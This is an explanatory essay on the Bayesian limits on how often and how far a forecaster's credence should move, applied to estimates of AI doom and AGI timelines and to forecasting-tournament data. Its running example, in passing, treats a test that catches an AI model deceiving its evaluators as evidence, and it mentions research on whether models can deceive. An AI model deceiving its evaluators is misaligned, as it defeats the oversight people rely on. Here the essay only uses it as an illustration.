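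None of this limits how often a credence may change direction if the swings keep getting smaller. Leike and Hutter construct martingales that, with high probability, never stop oscillating around a level. Cycle counts can also miss many swings. Ana's credence could go between 21% and 29% fifty times without completing a cycle between 20% and 30%. Augenblick and Rabin avoid this problem by adding up the squares of all changes in credence, a total they call belief movement.

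### What the limits can prove about one person

Suppose Ana's weekly record of her credence shows three full cycles from 33% to 66% and back. Under her starting beliefs, the chance of this was at most 1.6%. She may have updated correctly on an unusual run of evidence. She may also have started from a misleading prior, as the simulated interest rate forecasters did, or she may not have been updating on evidence at all.

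The 1.6% is also not the probability that Ana is a good Bayesian, which depends on how likely her record would be if she weren't. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that she updates correctly and that her numbers follow her mood, and we think her moods would produce such a record half the time. If we share her starting beliefs, the likelihood ratio is at least 0.5 ÷ 0.016, so we should now favor the mood explanation by at least 30 to 1. The record would be much weaker evidence if her moods also rarely caused such large swings.

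The calculation also assumes that we chose the levels before looking at the record. That assumption fails if someone searches a long record for the two levels that Ana crossed most often and then calculates how unlikely those crossings were. For a single rise, we can take the highest point from the record as long as we fixed the starting point beforehand. If Ana starts at 5% and peaks at 50%, she had at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. But if we pick her lowest point in hindsight and measure from there to a later peak, this limit no longer applies.

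Choosing the person afterwards causes the same problem. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, gives an example from the race for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. On the prediction market Intrade, contracts paid 100 if a given candidate won, so the price worked like a probability. Newt Gingrich's price fell from 20 to 10 in December 2011, recovered, and fell from 20 to 10 again in late January. If prices are martingales, the chance that one candidate picked in advance, starting at 10 or below, would rise to 20 and fall back to 10 twice is at most (1/2 × 8/9)², or about 20%.

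But Gingrich was one of 16 leading candidates, and people noticed him because his price had moved so much. Aldous therefore counted the falls from 20 to 10 for all 16. In theory, if all the prices start below 20 and move in small steps, the expected total is (100 − 20) ÷ (20 − 10), or eight falls. The actual total was seven, including two each for Gingrich, Sarah Palin and Tim Pawlenty.

Commentators also thought that unusually many candidates had risen and then faded. Aldous checked this with another imaginary trader, who buys a contract on each candidate whose price reaches 20. Exactly one candidate wins the nomination, and that contract pays 100, so the trader breaks even if an average of five candidates reach 20. Five candidates did reach it. For a price of 12.5, the expected number is eight, and ten candidates reached it. The number of surprises was therefore about what one would expect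 in a race that began without a clear favorite.

Someone who searches public statements for the person whose p(doom) has changed most is selecting for a large swing, as in the Gingrich example. If 1,000 Bayesians start at 1%, up to 100 of them on average may reach 10%. Their changes may not be independent, because they are all estimating the same risk. One alarming discovery could move all 1,000 from 1% to 10% together, as long as they had given such a discovery no more than a 10% chance. If many skeptics become worried after the same news, their changes of mind may therefore provide little more evidence than one skeptic's would.

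The limits are much more conclusive about what people *expect* to happen to their credence. Suppose Ana says that her credence is 33% and will probably rise to 66% and fall back three times this year. These two claims are inconsistent when she makes them, so she can't blame bad luck. She could still say, much as Christiano does, that she expects the numbers she gives to vary, but not her credence.

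### Very low and very high estimates

The limits are especially strict for people with extreme estimates. Carlsmith gives the example of David Thorstad, a philosopher who reviewed Carlsmith's 2021 report and put the probability of doom by 2070 at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. At that credence, Thorstad should have thought his chance of ever reaching 0.2% was at most 1 in 10,000, of ever reaching 1% at most 1 in 50,000, and of ever reaching 20% at most 1 in a million.

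Thorstad's figure comes from multiplying his estimates for six steps in Carlsmith's argument:

| Step | Thorstad's probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People become able to build the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070 | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 20% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 0.1% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 30% |
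| This grows until humanity has lost control | 0.5% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 98% |

Thorstad gave the first step 75%, so learning for certain that people would be able to build such systems would raise his estimate by only a third, to about one in 3.75 million. Carlsmith warns skeptics that someone who expects impressive AI but thinks the rest of the argument is wrong can't jump to 1% just because impressive AI has arrived. They would need to learn something surprising about the later steps.

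Carlsmith reports that Thorstad later called his own number "too generous" and doubted whether estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad still rejects the argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity. He says the argument depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis (roughly, that agents with very different goals would all find power useful), and that none of the leading defenses establishes a version that strong. In his review, he had already asked for a better argument for this thesis.

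Skeptics can also use the inequality to check whether their estimate is too low. Since r ≤ p ÷ q, today's credence p must be at least r × q. Carlsmith imagines someone who stays below one in a thousand because the argument for doom has no conventional academic support, such as a paper in *Nature*. Suppose this person thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear within ten years and raise their credence above 1%. Then their credence today must already be above 10% × 1%, or one in a thousand. Carlsmith more than doubled his own estimate of 5% soon after publishing it. By the same rule, when his estimate was 5%, he should have put the chance of it ever more than doubling below 50%.

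The limits also apply to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone whose credence is 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance that future evidence will ever lower it to 99%.

Such calculations assume that the extreme number was a real credence. Carlsmith illustrates the danger of assuming this with an imaginary conversation about whether the next US president will be a potato. Pressed to give any number at all, you say one in 10^50. Your questioner is astonished, so you change it to one in 10^40. The questioner points out that your estimate has risen more than a billionfold in a second, which you should have thought almost impossible, and concludes that you are a bad Bayesian.

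A Bayesian's credence does have at most a one in ten billion chance of rising from one in 10^50 to one in 10^40. But you had no settled credence of one in 10^50, let alone a view of how it might change over the next few seconds. You made up a number because someone insisted, and then made up another. Carlsmith thinks estimates of AI doom are very different from this and worth debating, though he warns that extreme numbers make Bayesian reasoning especially brittle for humans.

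Even converting such numbers is easy to get wrong. 0.00002% is one in five million, but Carlsmith's essay originally gave it as one in five hundred thousand, and a reader who noticed the mistake suggested one in fifty million.

Thorstad's number is somewhere between a rough guess and a carefully measured estimate. He had reasons for thinking each step likely or unlikely, but few people can reliably tell a credence of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. If he had written 0.5% for the third step and 2.5% for the fifth, he would have sounded just as skeptical about both, but his final estimate would have been 25 times higher. If one in five million was his real credence, he should have given a rise that large at most a 4% chance. But if it was the product of two rough guesses, he could have reached the higher number on another day without any new evidence.

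## How much total movement should a Bayesian expect?

Belief movement is the sum of the squares of all changes in a credence, however small. If Ana's credence goes from 20% to 30% and back, her belief movement is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Squaring gives large changes much more weight than small ones. One jump from 20% to 30% adds 0.01, while ten one-point rises over the same range add only 0.001 in total. If we added up the absolute sizes of the changes instead, there would be no limit, because, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, a Bayesian whose credence moves up and down in small enough steps can cover any total distance.

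### Why movement and uncertainty balance

Augenblick and Rabin compare movement with uncertainty, which they measure as p(1 − p). Uncertainty is zero for someone who is certain either way and peaks at 0.25 for someone at 50%. Ana's uncertainty at 20% is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Uncertainty reduction is the amount her uncertainty falls over a period, and it is negative if she ends up less certain than she began.

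Let p be her credence now and q her credence after the next piece of evidence. Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)]

Multiplying out gives

q² − 2pq + p² − p + p² + q − q² = 2p² − 2pq − p + q

which factors into

(2p − 1)(p − q)

Ana already knows p, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. By conservation of expected evidence, the average value of q is p, so the average value of p − q is zero. Her expected excess movement is therefore zero, which means her expected movement equals her expected uncertainty reduction.

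Her safety test shows how this works:

| Result | Chance | New credence | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test catches deception | 36% | 33.3% | 0.0178 | −0.0622 | 0.08 |
| Test comes back clean | 64% | 12.5% | 0.0056 | 0.0506 | −0.045 |
| Weighted average | | 20% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the test catches deception, Ana's estimate changes and she becomes less certain. A clean result changes her estimate less and leaves her more certain. The movement in her estimate doesn't equal the reduction in her uncertainty in either case, but the two are equal when averaged over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

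The same argument applies to every later piece of evidence, whatever her credence is by then, so we can add up the steps. Her uncertainty after one step is her uncertainty before the next, and all the intermediate values cancel. Over any period,

expected movement = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty at the end

If Ana will eventually learn whether the catastrophe happens, her uncertainty at the end will be zero. Her expected movement from now until then is therefore p(1 − p), or 0.16, whether she gets one decisive report or thousands of ambiguous ones.

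Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins. Before the first toss, your credence that both will land heads is 25%. If the first lands heads, your credence rises to 50%, and the second toss moves it to 100% or 0%. If the first lands tails, your credence falls to 0% and stays there.

| Tosses | Credences | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
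| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4. If you look only after both coins have landed, your credence has a one in four chance of jumping from 25% to 100%, a movement of 9/16, and a three in four chance of dropping to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average is again 3/16.

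A Bayesian should expect little total movement in p(doom). Someone at 33% should expect a total of 0.221 from all the evidence they will ever receive, including learning whether the catastrophe happens. If Christiano's day-to-day figures were real changes in his credence, going from 33% to 66% and back once would produce movement of 0.218.

If Ana has already moved by 0.16 and is back at 20%, she should still expect another 0.16 of movement from then on. Her estimate has moved more than she expected, but that is no reason to expect more or less movement later.

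### Testing one person's record

Movement can't be negative, so its average limits how often it can be large. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25. The chance of a total above 5 is at most 5%, because a higher chance would by itself bring the average above 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. In general, total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the starting uncertainty.

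Augenblick and Rabin lower the cutoff by also limiting the variance of total movement. The expected movement still to come is never more than 0.25, because uncertainty is never higher than that, so however much movement has already occurred, much more is unlikely. The resulting limit on the variance lowers the cutoff for a starting credence of 50% from 5 to 2.69. A more complicated proof lowers it to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true value is near 1.31.

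Even 2.69 is a lot of movement. To reach it, someone would have to switch between 33% and 66% about 25 times, or make 269 changes of ten percentage points each.

The reversal limits can be far more sensitive than the cutoffs on total movement. Suppose a person's credence starts at 10% and then alternates weekly between 5% and 15%. Each ten-point change adds 0.01 to total movement. The simple cutoff for a 10% start is 20 × 0.09 = 1.8, so they would pass it after about 180 weeks, or three and a half years. They would pass the improved cutoff of 1.64 only about 16 weeks sooner.

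Under the reversal limit, a Bayesian at 5% has at most a 1/3 chance of ever reaching 15%, and from there at most an 85/95 chance of returning to 5%. One full cycle therefore has at most a 30% chance, and three cycles at most 2.7%. This person completes three cycles in six weeks, but their movement over those cycles is only 0.06, less than the total of 0.09 they should have expected when they started.

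The movement test is slow here because it has to allow for every way of accumulating movement, including one big jump. If a person at 10% is about to learn the answer, they have a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, a movement of 0.81. That outcome alone contributes 0.081 to their expected total of 0.09. A total of 0.06 is not unusual by comparison, and the test doesn't take into account that this person reached it by repeatedly returning to the same two numbers.

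The reversal limit also shrinks faster than the simple movement limit. Each extra cycle multiplies the reversal limit by about 0.3, while doubling the movement halves the simple movement limit. By week 180, when the movement test first reaches 5%, the reversal limit has fallen below one in 10^47.

Movement is more useful for irregular records, since Ana's fifty swings between 21% and 29% all count towards the total.

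There is no similar test for moving too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, which could happen on any day. An observer initially gives him a 50% chance. If he never makes a gaffe, that credence climbs to 100% in tiny daily steps, and the squares of those steps add up to almost zero. The average total is still 0.25, but nearly all of it comes from the cases where he makes a gaffe and the credence falls to zero. Someone whose p(doom) has barely changed in ten years could therefore be a good Bayesian who never saw the one kind of evidence that would have changed it a lot.

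Reporting noise is variation in stated numbers that reflects no change in the evidence or the underlying credence. It biases the test toward finding too much movement. Suppose Ana updates correctly, but each week she reports a number that differs from her credence by a random error with a standard deviation of five points. Each change between two reports includes two of these errors, which add 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the expected movement. After 32 weeks they have added 0.16, as much as she should expect from all the evidence about AI she will ever receive. Augenblick and Rabin argue that small errors make little difference in practice. If the fluctuations are large and occur in the person's real beliefs, they think it may be right to conclude that the person isn't Bayesian.

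### What many questions can reveal

The test becomes much stronger when a forecaster answers many unrelated questions, because lucky and unlucky runs average out. For 200 independent questions that all start at 50%, the expected total is 50, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that the actual total has at least a 95% chance of lying between 14.6 and 85.4. With 200 questions there is also a lower cutoff, and the upper cutoff is 1.7 times the expected total, compared with almost 11 times for a single question.

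Their main test is less cautious. It checks whether the average excess movement across all the changes in a dataset differs from zero by more than chance would explain, using the usual normal approximation. Based on simulations, they recommend using it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Ana expects a total movement of 0.16 from her question, so we would need about 19 questions like hers to reach 3. Since p(doom) is one question, her answers to it would not normally be enough.

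By the formula (2p − 1)(p − q), when a forecaster starts below 50%, a rise counts as positive excess and a fall as negative, and the signs reverse above 50%. A positive average therefore means that the forecaster's credences tend to drift towards 50%. A move from exactly 50% always has zero excess, so the average can't detect mistakes made there.

Base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to what one already believed, produces such a drift. Augenblick and Rabin model it by raising the old odds to a power below 1 before applying the new evidence. With a power of 0.75, Ana's odds of 1 to 4 would move towards even odds, putting her at 26% before she had learned anything. In their simulation of 20 pieces of evidence followed by the answer, people with this bias moved 2.44 times as much as their uncertainty fell. People who instead overstated the strength of each piece of evidence,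 raising its likelihood ratio to the power of 1.25, moved 1.27 times as much as their uncertainty fell.

Different errors can also cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who does this might update too much on daily AI news and too little on a major discovery, and so have an average excess movement close to zero.

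### How often should p(doom) change by a point?

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, used the same mathematics to argue that small changes in p(doom) should be common. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, he imagines a credence that starts at 50% and goes up or down by one point at a time, with equal chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the movement, and the expected total is 0.25, so the expected number of steps is

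0.25 ÷ 0.0001 = 2,500

If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is between four and five one-point changes every week.

Kwa expects somewhat fewer small changes in practice, because some news will cause a large change, which leaves less movement for the small ones, and because most people don't start at 50%. He still thinks the price in an ideal prediction market on doom would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

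Lawrence Chan, another AI safety researcher, replied with the general rule and applied it to other starting points. The table adds a starting point of 5% and a typical weekly change, which is the size of update that would produce the expected total if someone made one every week for ten years and then learned the answer.

| Credence now | Expected total movement | Expected one-point changes | Typical weekly change over ten years |
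|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2,500 | 2.2 points |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1,600 | 1.8 points |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 475 | 1.0 point |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 99 | 0.4 points |

These are averages, and Chan warns that an average can be a poor guide to what will probably happen. Someone who starts at 1% and moves one point at a time has a 50% chance of hitting zero on the first step, but a few very long sequences bring the average up to 99 steps.

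How often Ana should expect changes also depends on the deadline. If her evidence arrives evenly until 2100, her 1,600 changes are spread over more than 70 years, so she should expect about two every five weeks.

Chan's main objection is that evidence may not arrive in small pieces. He imagines someone who puts doom at 50%, thinks it is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, and expects no sign of it beforehand. Each week without doom lowers this person's estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. The estimate would change by more than one point only in the week doom happened, and there is a 50% chance that it never happens, so the expected number of such weeks is only 0.5.

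Both models satisfy the identity. In Chan's model, the squares of the weekly changes before any doom add up to less than 0.001 over the ten years. If doom comes, the credence jumps to 100% from wherever it has fallen to by then, and the square of that jump averages 0.5. Since doom has a 50% chance, the expected total is 0.25, the same as in Kwa's model. The identity determines how much total movement a person should expect, but not how many changes make it up.

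Several readers also objected that it is arbitrary to model p(doom) as a random walk in one-point steps, since real news comes in bursts. Kwa replied that the stock market is also bursty, yet the S&P 500 often moves by 1% in a week and moves by 10% in a week only a couple of times a decade. Chan agreed that the random walk is just an illustration. The important quantity is the share of total movement that comes from small changes. Suppose half comes from ten-point changes and half from one-point changes. Someone at 50% should then expect about a dozen ten-point changes over ten years (0.125 ÷ 0.01 = 12.5), but also 1,250 one-point changes, or more than two a week.

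After discussing it, Kwa and Chan agreed that a Bayesian's estimate changes by a point in most weeks under some reasonable models but not others. They also agreed that a sufficiently smart agent would almost never be in the situation Chan had described, where no evidence arrives until the event itself. Kwa thought people can reasonably make many small updates about AI. Chan was less sure that most people should, though he found it plausible for someone who learns a lot about AI in an average week.

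Chan and Kwa disagree partly about AI and partly about the person following it. Chan's model better fits someone who expects dangerous AI to behave well until it suddenly does harm, since they will learn little from most of what they read. Kwa's better fits someone who thinks safety tests, accidents and research results are all informative, as long as they keep up with that evidence. A person who thinks about the risk only twice a year will make two larger changes instead of dozens of small ones.

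Neither recommends aiming for a one-point change every week. They advise thinking about the question itself instead of focusing on individual news articles or counting updates. They also note that people leave their emotional fluctuations out of the p(doom) they report.

### Five points every few weeks

One reader of Kwa's post had noticed their own p(doom) often moving by five points within one to three weeks, and wondered whether Bayesianism allows this. They worked out the answer from Kwa's model. A five-point change adds 0.05² = 0.0025, so starting from 50% they should expect

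0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = 100

such changes. Over ten years, that is ten a year, or a little less than one a month. At the reader's actual rate there would be about 170 changes in ten years if they came every three weeks, and 520 if they came every week. The reader concluded that they were updating "too much".

A reply agreed "to some degree" but pointed out that information about a new AI model keeps arriving long after its release. First the developer publishes benchmark results, then people try the model, and over the following months researchers find ways to get better results from it and study whether it can deceive them. This is a good reason to expect frequent changes, but not changes this large. The reader's calculation already assumes that evidence arrives steadily for ten years. If the evidence from each release is spread over more pieces of news, each piece should usually move the estimate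 by less than five points.

The reader's rate makes more sense if they expect to be nearly certain of the answer much sooner. A hundred five-point changes take about two years at one a week, or just under six years at one every three weeks. Someone who thinks the next few years will settle whether humanity survives AI can expect their estimate to move this often during those years, but should expect it to become very stable afterwards.

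Even ten years of changes at the reader's rate would not prove that they had updated badly. Their total movement would be about 0.43 at the slower rate and 1.3 at the faster one. By the simple limit, a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 58% chance of reaching 0.43 and at most a 19% chance of reaching 1.3. Both totals are well below the 2.69 needed to reject Bayesian updating at the 5% level. The reversal limit would give stronger evidence against Bayesian updating if the reader kept moving back and forth between the same two numbers, but they didn't say whether they did.

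The reader would be inconsistent, though, if they *expected* to continue like this for ten years. A person at 50% who expects 170 changes of five points expects a total movement of at least 0.43, but a credence of 50% implies an expected total of 0.25.

The reader suspected that most of the changes came from logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from information one already has. If so, they were working through arguments more than reacting to events, and the calculation doesn't directly apply, because it assumes that a person immediately sees everything their evidence implies.

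### Why forecast dates can swing more freely

The limit on total movement depends on credences staying between 0% and 100%. Augenblick and Rabin show that there is no such limit for expected values, which are probability-weighted averages of a quantity such as next year's inflation or AGI's arrival date.

They imagine a number that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. A Bayesian's credence will practically never do this, but the expected value of something that will turn out to be either 10 billion or minus 10 billion can be very likely to. When the expected value is 0.01, it can be almost certain to rise to 0.99, because minus 10 billion is so distant that a minute chance of falling there keeps the average change at zero. At 0.99, an equally small chance of a rise to plus 10 billion balances an almost certain fall to 0.01.

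AGI has no latest possible arrival date, so something similar can happen to forecasts of it. Suppose a forecaster's expected date is ten years away. They could be 99% sure that next month it will be only five years away, provided they see a 1% chance that it will be 505 years away:

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 505 = 10

Moves towards later dates are more restricted, because AGI can't arrive in the past. Ville's inequality applies to any quantity of this kind that can't fall below zero, so a forecaster who expects AGI in five years should assign at most a 50% chance to their expected date ever being ten or more years from today. But without a latest possible date, the squared changes can still be arbitrarily large on average.

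Augenblick and Rabin prove a version of the identity for expected values, in which expected movement equals the expected reduction in variance. The variance is the average squared distance between the possible dates and the expected date. If a forecaster's dates have a standard deviation of ten years, the variance is 100. A five-year change in the expected date adds 25 to the movement, so the forecaster should expect about four such changes before AGI arrives. With a standard deviation of 50 years, they should expect a hundred. We therefore can't tell whether a forecaster has made too many revisions or too few without knowing how they spread probability over the possible dates.

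A latest possible date would limit the expected movement only a little. If someone expects AGI in ten years and is certain it will come within a hundred, the variance can be at most 10 × 90 = 900, which still allows an average of 36 five-year changes in their estimate.

Forecasters usually publish a median, the date by which they think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't apply to medians. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50.1% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 49.9% chance of arriving in 2040, so their median is 2030. If minor news swaps those two probabilities, their median moves to 2040, even though their credence in the earlier date has fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. The median could move back to 2030 the following week.

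Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, provides a real example. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in 2018 he gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and that in early 2020 he gave it a 40% chance. The project estimates that his median arrival date moved from about 2070 to about 2050 over the same period, so a ten-point change in one credence accompanied a change of about twenty years in the median.

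His median later fell to 2027, where it stayed from late 2022 until early 2025, and by January 2026 it had risen to the end of 2030. Three months later he had moved towards earlier dates again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for AI that could replace all of a leading company's human programmers had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. We can't tell from the medians alone whether these reversals are the mistake that the movement test is designed to detect.

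A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. One of its forecasters replied on the project's blog that uncertainty should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise. If progress turns out to be slow, the forecast moves later and the possible dates spread over more years. The identity for expected values allows this increase in uncertainty, just as it allows Ana to become less certain after a failed safety test.

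To apply the original identity to AI timelines, someone would have to ask a forecaster repeatedly for the probability that AGI will arrive by one fixed date. That probability is a credence, so it has the same limits as p(doom). Kokotajlo's change from 30% to 40% on the question about 2040 was a movement of 0.01. At 30%, he should have expected a total movement of 0.21 by the time he learned the answer.

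## Do skilled forecasters and markets move more than Bayesians would?

Volunteers in a forecasting tournament moved their estimates about 20% more than Bayesians should, while prices on a large betting exchange moved by close to the Bayesian amount. Both results come from Augenblick and Rabin, who tested three large sets of forecasts in the 2019 manuscript of a paper they published in 2021. For each set, they divided the average movement by the average reduction in uncertainty. With this much data, Bayesian forecasts should give a ratio very close to 1.

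| Forecasts | Data | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament volunteers on world politics | 593,218 reports by 3,408 people on 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website | More than 900,000 probabilities from 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange | 7.4 million prices from 286,257 sporting events | 1.05 |

The tournament began in 2011, and the data go up to 2014. Its organizers recruited people through professional societies, research centers and alumni associations, and encouraged them to keep their probabilities up to date. Most forecasters didn't record a final 0% or 100% once the outcome was known, so Augenblick and Rabin added it for them. Without these additions, the ratio is higher, at 1.32.

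About 64% of the forecasters moved their forecasts too much, and the same people tended to do so again. The correlation between a person's excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.23 overall, and 0.71 among people who made more reports than average. Chance differences in the news would not produce this correlation, so the excess looks like a personal habit.

Reporting noise could also be a personal habit. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points when a forecaster was at 50% to explain all the excess movement, which they found implausibly large. But Christiano's day-to-day answers of 33%, 50% and 66% have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Noise that large may be rare in forecasts of elections and wars, but at least one careful person reports it in his estimates of AI doom.

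FanGraphs estimates a baseball team's chance of winning from how often teams won from the same situation over roughly the previous ten years, so its estimates don't depend on anyone's mood. In May 2008, for example, a home run that tied a game at 6–6 raised the San Diego Padres' chance from 26.8% to 59.6%. The site's probabilities still moved about 7% less than a Bayesian's would. Augenblick and Rabin suggest this may be because baseball changed. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the site will give them a 90% chance and then raise it to 100% when they win. That jump adds only 0.01 to movement but removes 0.09 of uncertainty.

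They also show that a forecaster can be well calibrated and still violate conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a team always wins after leading 2–0 but wins only 75% of all games in which it leads 2–1. A program that uses only the current score, and so ignores the earlier 2–0 lead, will drop from 100% to 75% when the other team scores. Each of its probabilities matches the historical frequency, but a forecaster should never move down from 100%. The calibration check that Lewis recommends would not detect this mistake.

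In *Analysis of Excess Movement in nflfastR's Win Probability Prediction Streams*, Caprini (2022) quotes the same three ratios from a 2020 version of the paper and runs the same test on two other sports models. The ratio was 0.96 for a season of American football and 0.99 for 500 baseball games, and neither differed significantly from 1. But these samples are much smaller, and neither result rules out a shortfall as large as FanGraphs'.

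On Betfair, much of the small excess movement came from tiny trades. When Augenblick and Rabin removed trades below 1% of the average size, the ratio fell from 1.05 to 1.01, though American football was an exception at 1.16. They suggest that markets may dampen the excess movement of individuals, but the tournament participants forecast politics and the traders bet on sports, so comparing the two ratios can't establish this.

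### Which mistakes cause too much movement

Suppose Ana overreacts to her safety test by squaring the likelihood ratio. If the test catches deception, she treats a ratio of 2 as 4 and goes from 20% to 50% instead of 33.3%. If the test finds none, she falls to 7.5% instead of 12.5%. The two results are still 36% and 64% likely, so her average movement is 0.042, while her uncertainty falls by 0.025 on average. On average, she moves about 1.7 times as much as she should for the certainty she gains.

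If she underreacts by taking the square root of the ratio, she goes to 26.1% or 15.9%. Her average movement is then 0.0024, about half of her average uncertainty reduction of 0.0050.

Ana can also give the wrong weight to the credence she already had. Augenblick and Rabin model confirmation bias, the habit of favoring what one already believes, as giving the old credence too much weight, the reverse of base-rate neglect. If Ana's old odds are 1 to 4 and she raises them to the power of 1.25, her credence falls from 20% to 15% before she has learned anything.

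| Mistake | Movement compared with uncertainty reduction | Movement compared with a Bayesian who has the same evidence | Final certainty compared with that Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | More | More | Less |
| Overreaction | More | More | More |
| Confirmation bias | Less | Less | More |
| Underreaction | Less | Less | Less |

For base-rate neglect and confirmation bias, these patterns hold over a long series of evidence only if the bias is strong enough.

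The tournament's ratio of 1.20 is therefore consistent with base-rate neglect, overreaction or a mixture. Telling them apart would require knowing how certain a Bayesian with the same evidence would have become. Nobody knows that for geopolitical events or for p(doom), so a volatile p(doom) could come from giving too little weight to earlier reasons or too much to new reports.

### Too much from weak news, too little from strong news

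Laboratory studies have usually found that people react too little to evidence, which seems to contradict the tournament result. Augenblick and colleagues argue that the strength of the evidence explains much of the conflict, because earlier studies used hardly any weak evidence.

In one experiment, researchers showed 500 people two decks of cards, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and drew one card, and participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence by changing how many spades and diamonds each deck contained. Almost everyone adjusted their probabilities in the right direction, but people treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was and strong evidence as weaker than it was.

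Their explanation is that people can see which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they guess something closer to average. In the 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues fit this with a formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Converting back to likelihood ratios gives:

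| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 1.2 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 5.3 |

By this formula, people would read Ana's safety test almost correctly but overreact to most AI news, which is much weaker evidence. Suppose Ana is at 20% and reads an alarming story with a true ratio of 1.05. She would rise by 1.5 points instead of 0.8, which more than triples the movement. After 30 such stories and 20 equally weak reassuring ones, she would be at 38% instead of 29%. She would underreact to a major discovery, treating a ratio of 10 as if it were about 5.

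This extrapolates from single cards to months of news, and it probably overstates where Ana would end up. In another part of the experiment, participants reacted too little to the *number* of signals they received. The theory also assumes that people notice the evidence and know which way it points, but with AI news they often don't. When a company withholds a model that failed a safety test, one reader may take it as proof that the models are dangerous and another as proof that the tests work.

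Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern outside the card experiment. They asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot. The fans overreacted to shots early in the game, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to shots in the last quarter, which are much stronger evidence. Prices in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 stock index also moved too much when the outcome was distant and too little when it was near. For the options, the switch came about two weeks before expiry. Too much movement early and too little late may therefore partly cancel out in Betfair's overall ratio.

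If p(doom) behaves like these prices, people's estimates are now moving too much, since the question will probably remain open for years. The comparison assumes that news about AI is still weak evidence. Someone who thinks the next two years will decide the matter should expect strong evidence soon, and they risk reacting to it too little.

### Small, frequent revisions

The most accurate people in the tournament revised their forecasts often, but by small amounts. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 of its forecasters on 481 questions over four seasons, up to 2015. They randomly split each person's questions in half, then measured their forecasting habits on one half and their accuracy on the other.

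| Habit | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.432 |

On this scale, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. A forecaster could count as "frequent" without updating many times, because the average forecaster made only two forecasts per question, the initial one and one revision. The average revision was 20 points. The superforecasters, the 2% with the best scores each season, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

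Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that people should make smaller changes. In a simulation using the real forecasts, they shrank every revision by up to 30%, which made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate. Enlarging the revisions by 20–30% made the final forecasts 0.3% more accurate.

Forecasters who made small revisions did so mostly because their first forecasts were more accurate and needed less correction. People who revised often were no more accurate than others at the start, but their last forecasts were much more accurate. They also clicked on more news links, so some of their advantage probably came from keeping up with events.

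The organizers also ran an experiment in which about half of the participants, chosen at random, received an hour of training on using base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. The training made people more accurate and their revisions 12% smaller. A statistical analysis attributes 29% of the gain in accuracy to the smaller revisions. But the organizers didn't randomize the size of the revisions, so smaller revisions may not have caused that part of the gain. If the training improved people's first forecasts, it would have made them more accurate and also reduced the need for large revisions.

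Atanasov and colleagues also applied the movement test. People who made small revisions came close to the Bayesian standard, with an average excess movement of 0.006 per question, while people who made large ones had an excess of 0.074. These results suggest that people moved too much, which seems to conflict with the simulation, where larger revisions would have helped slightly.

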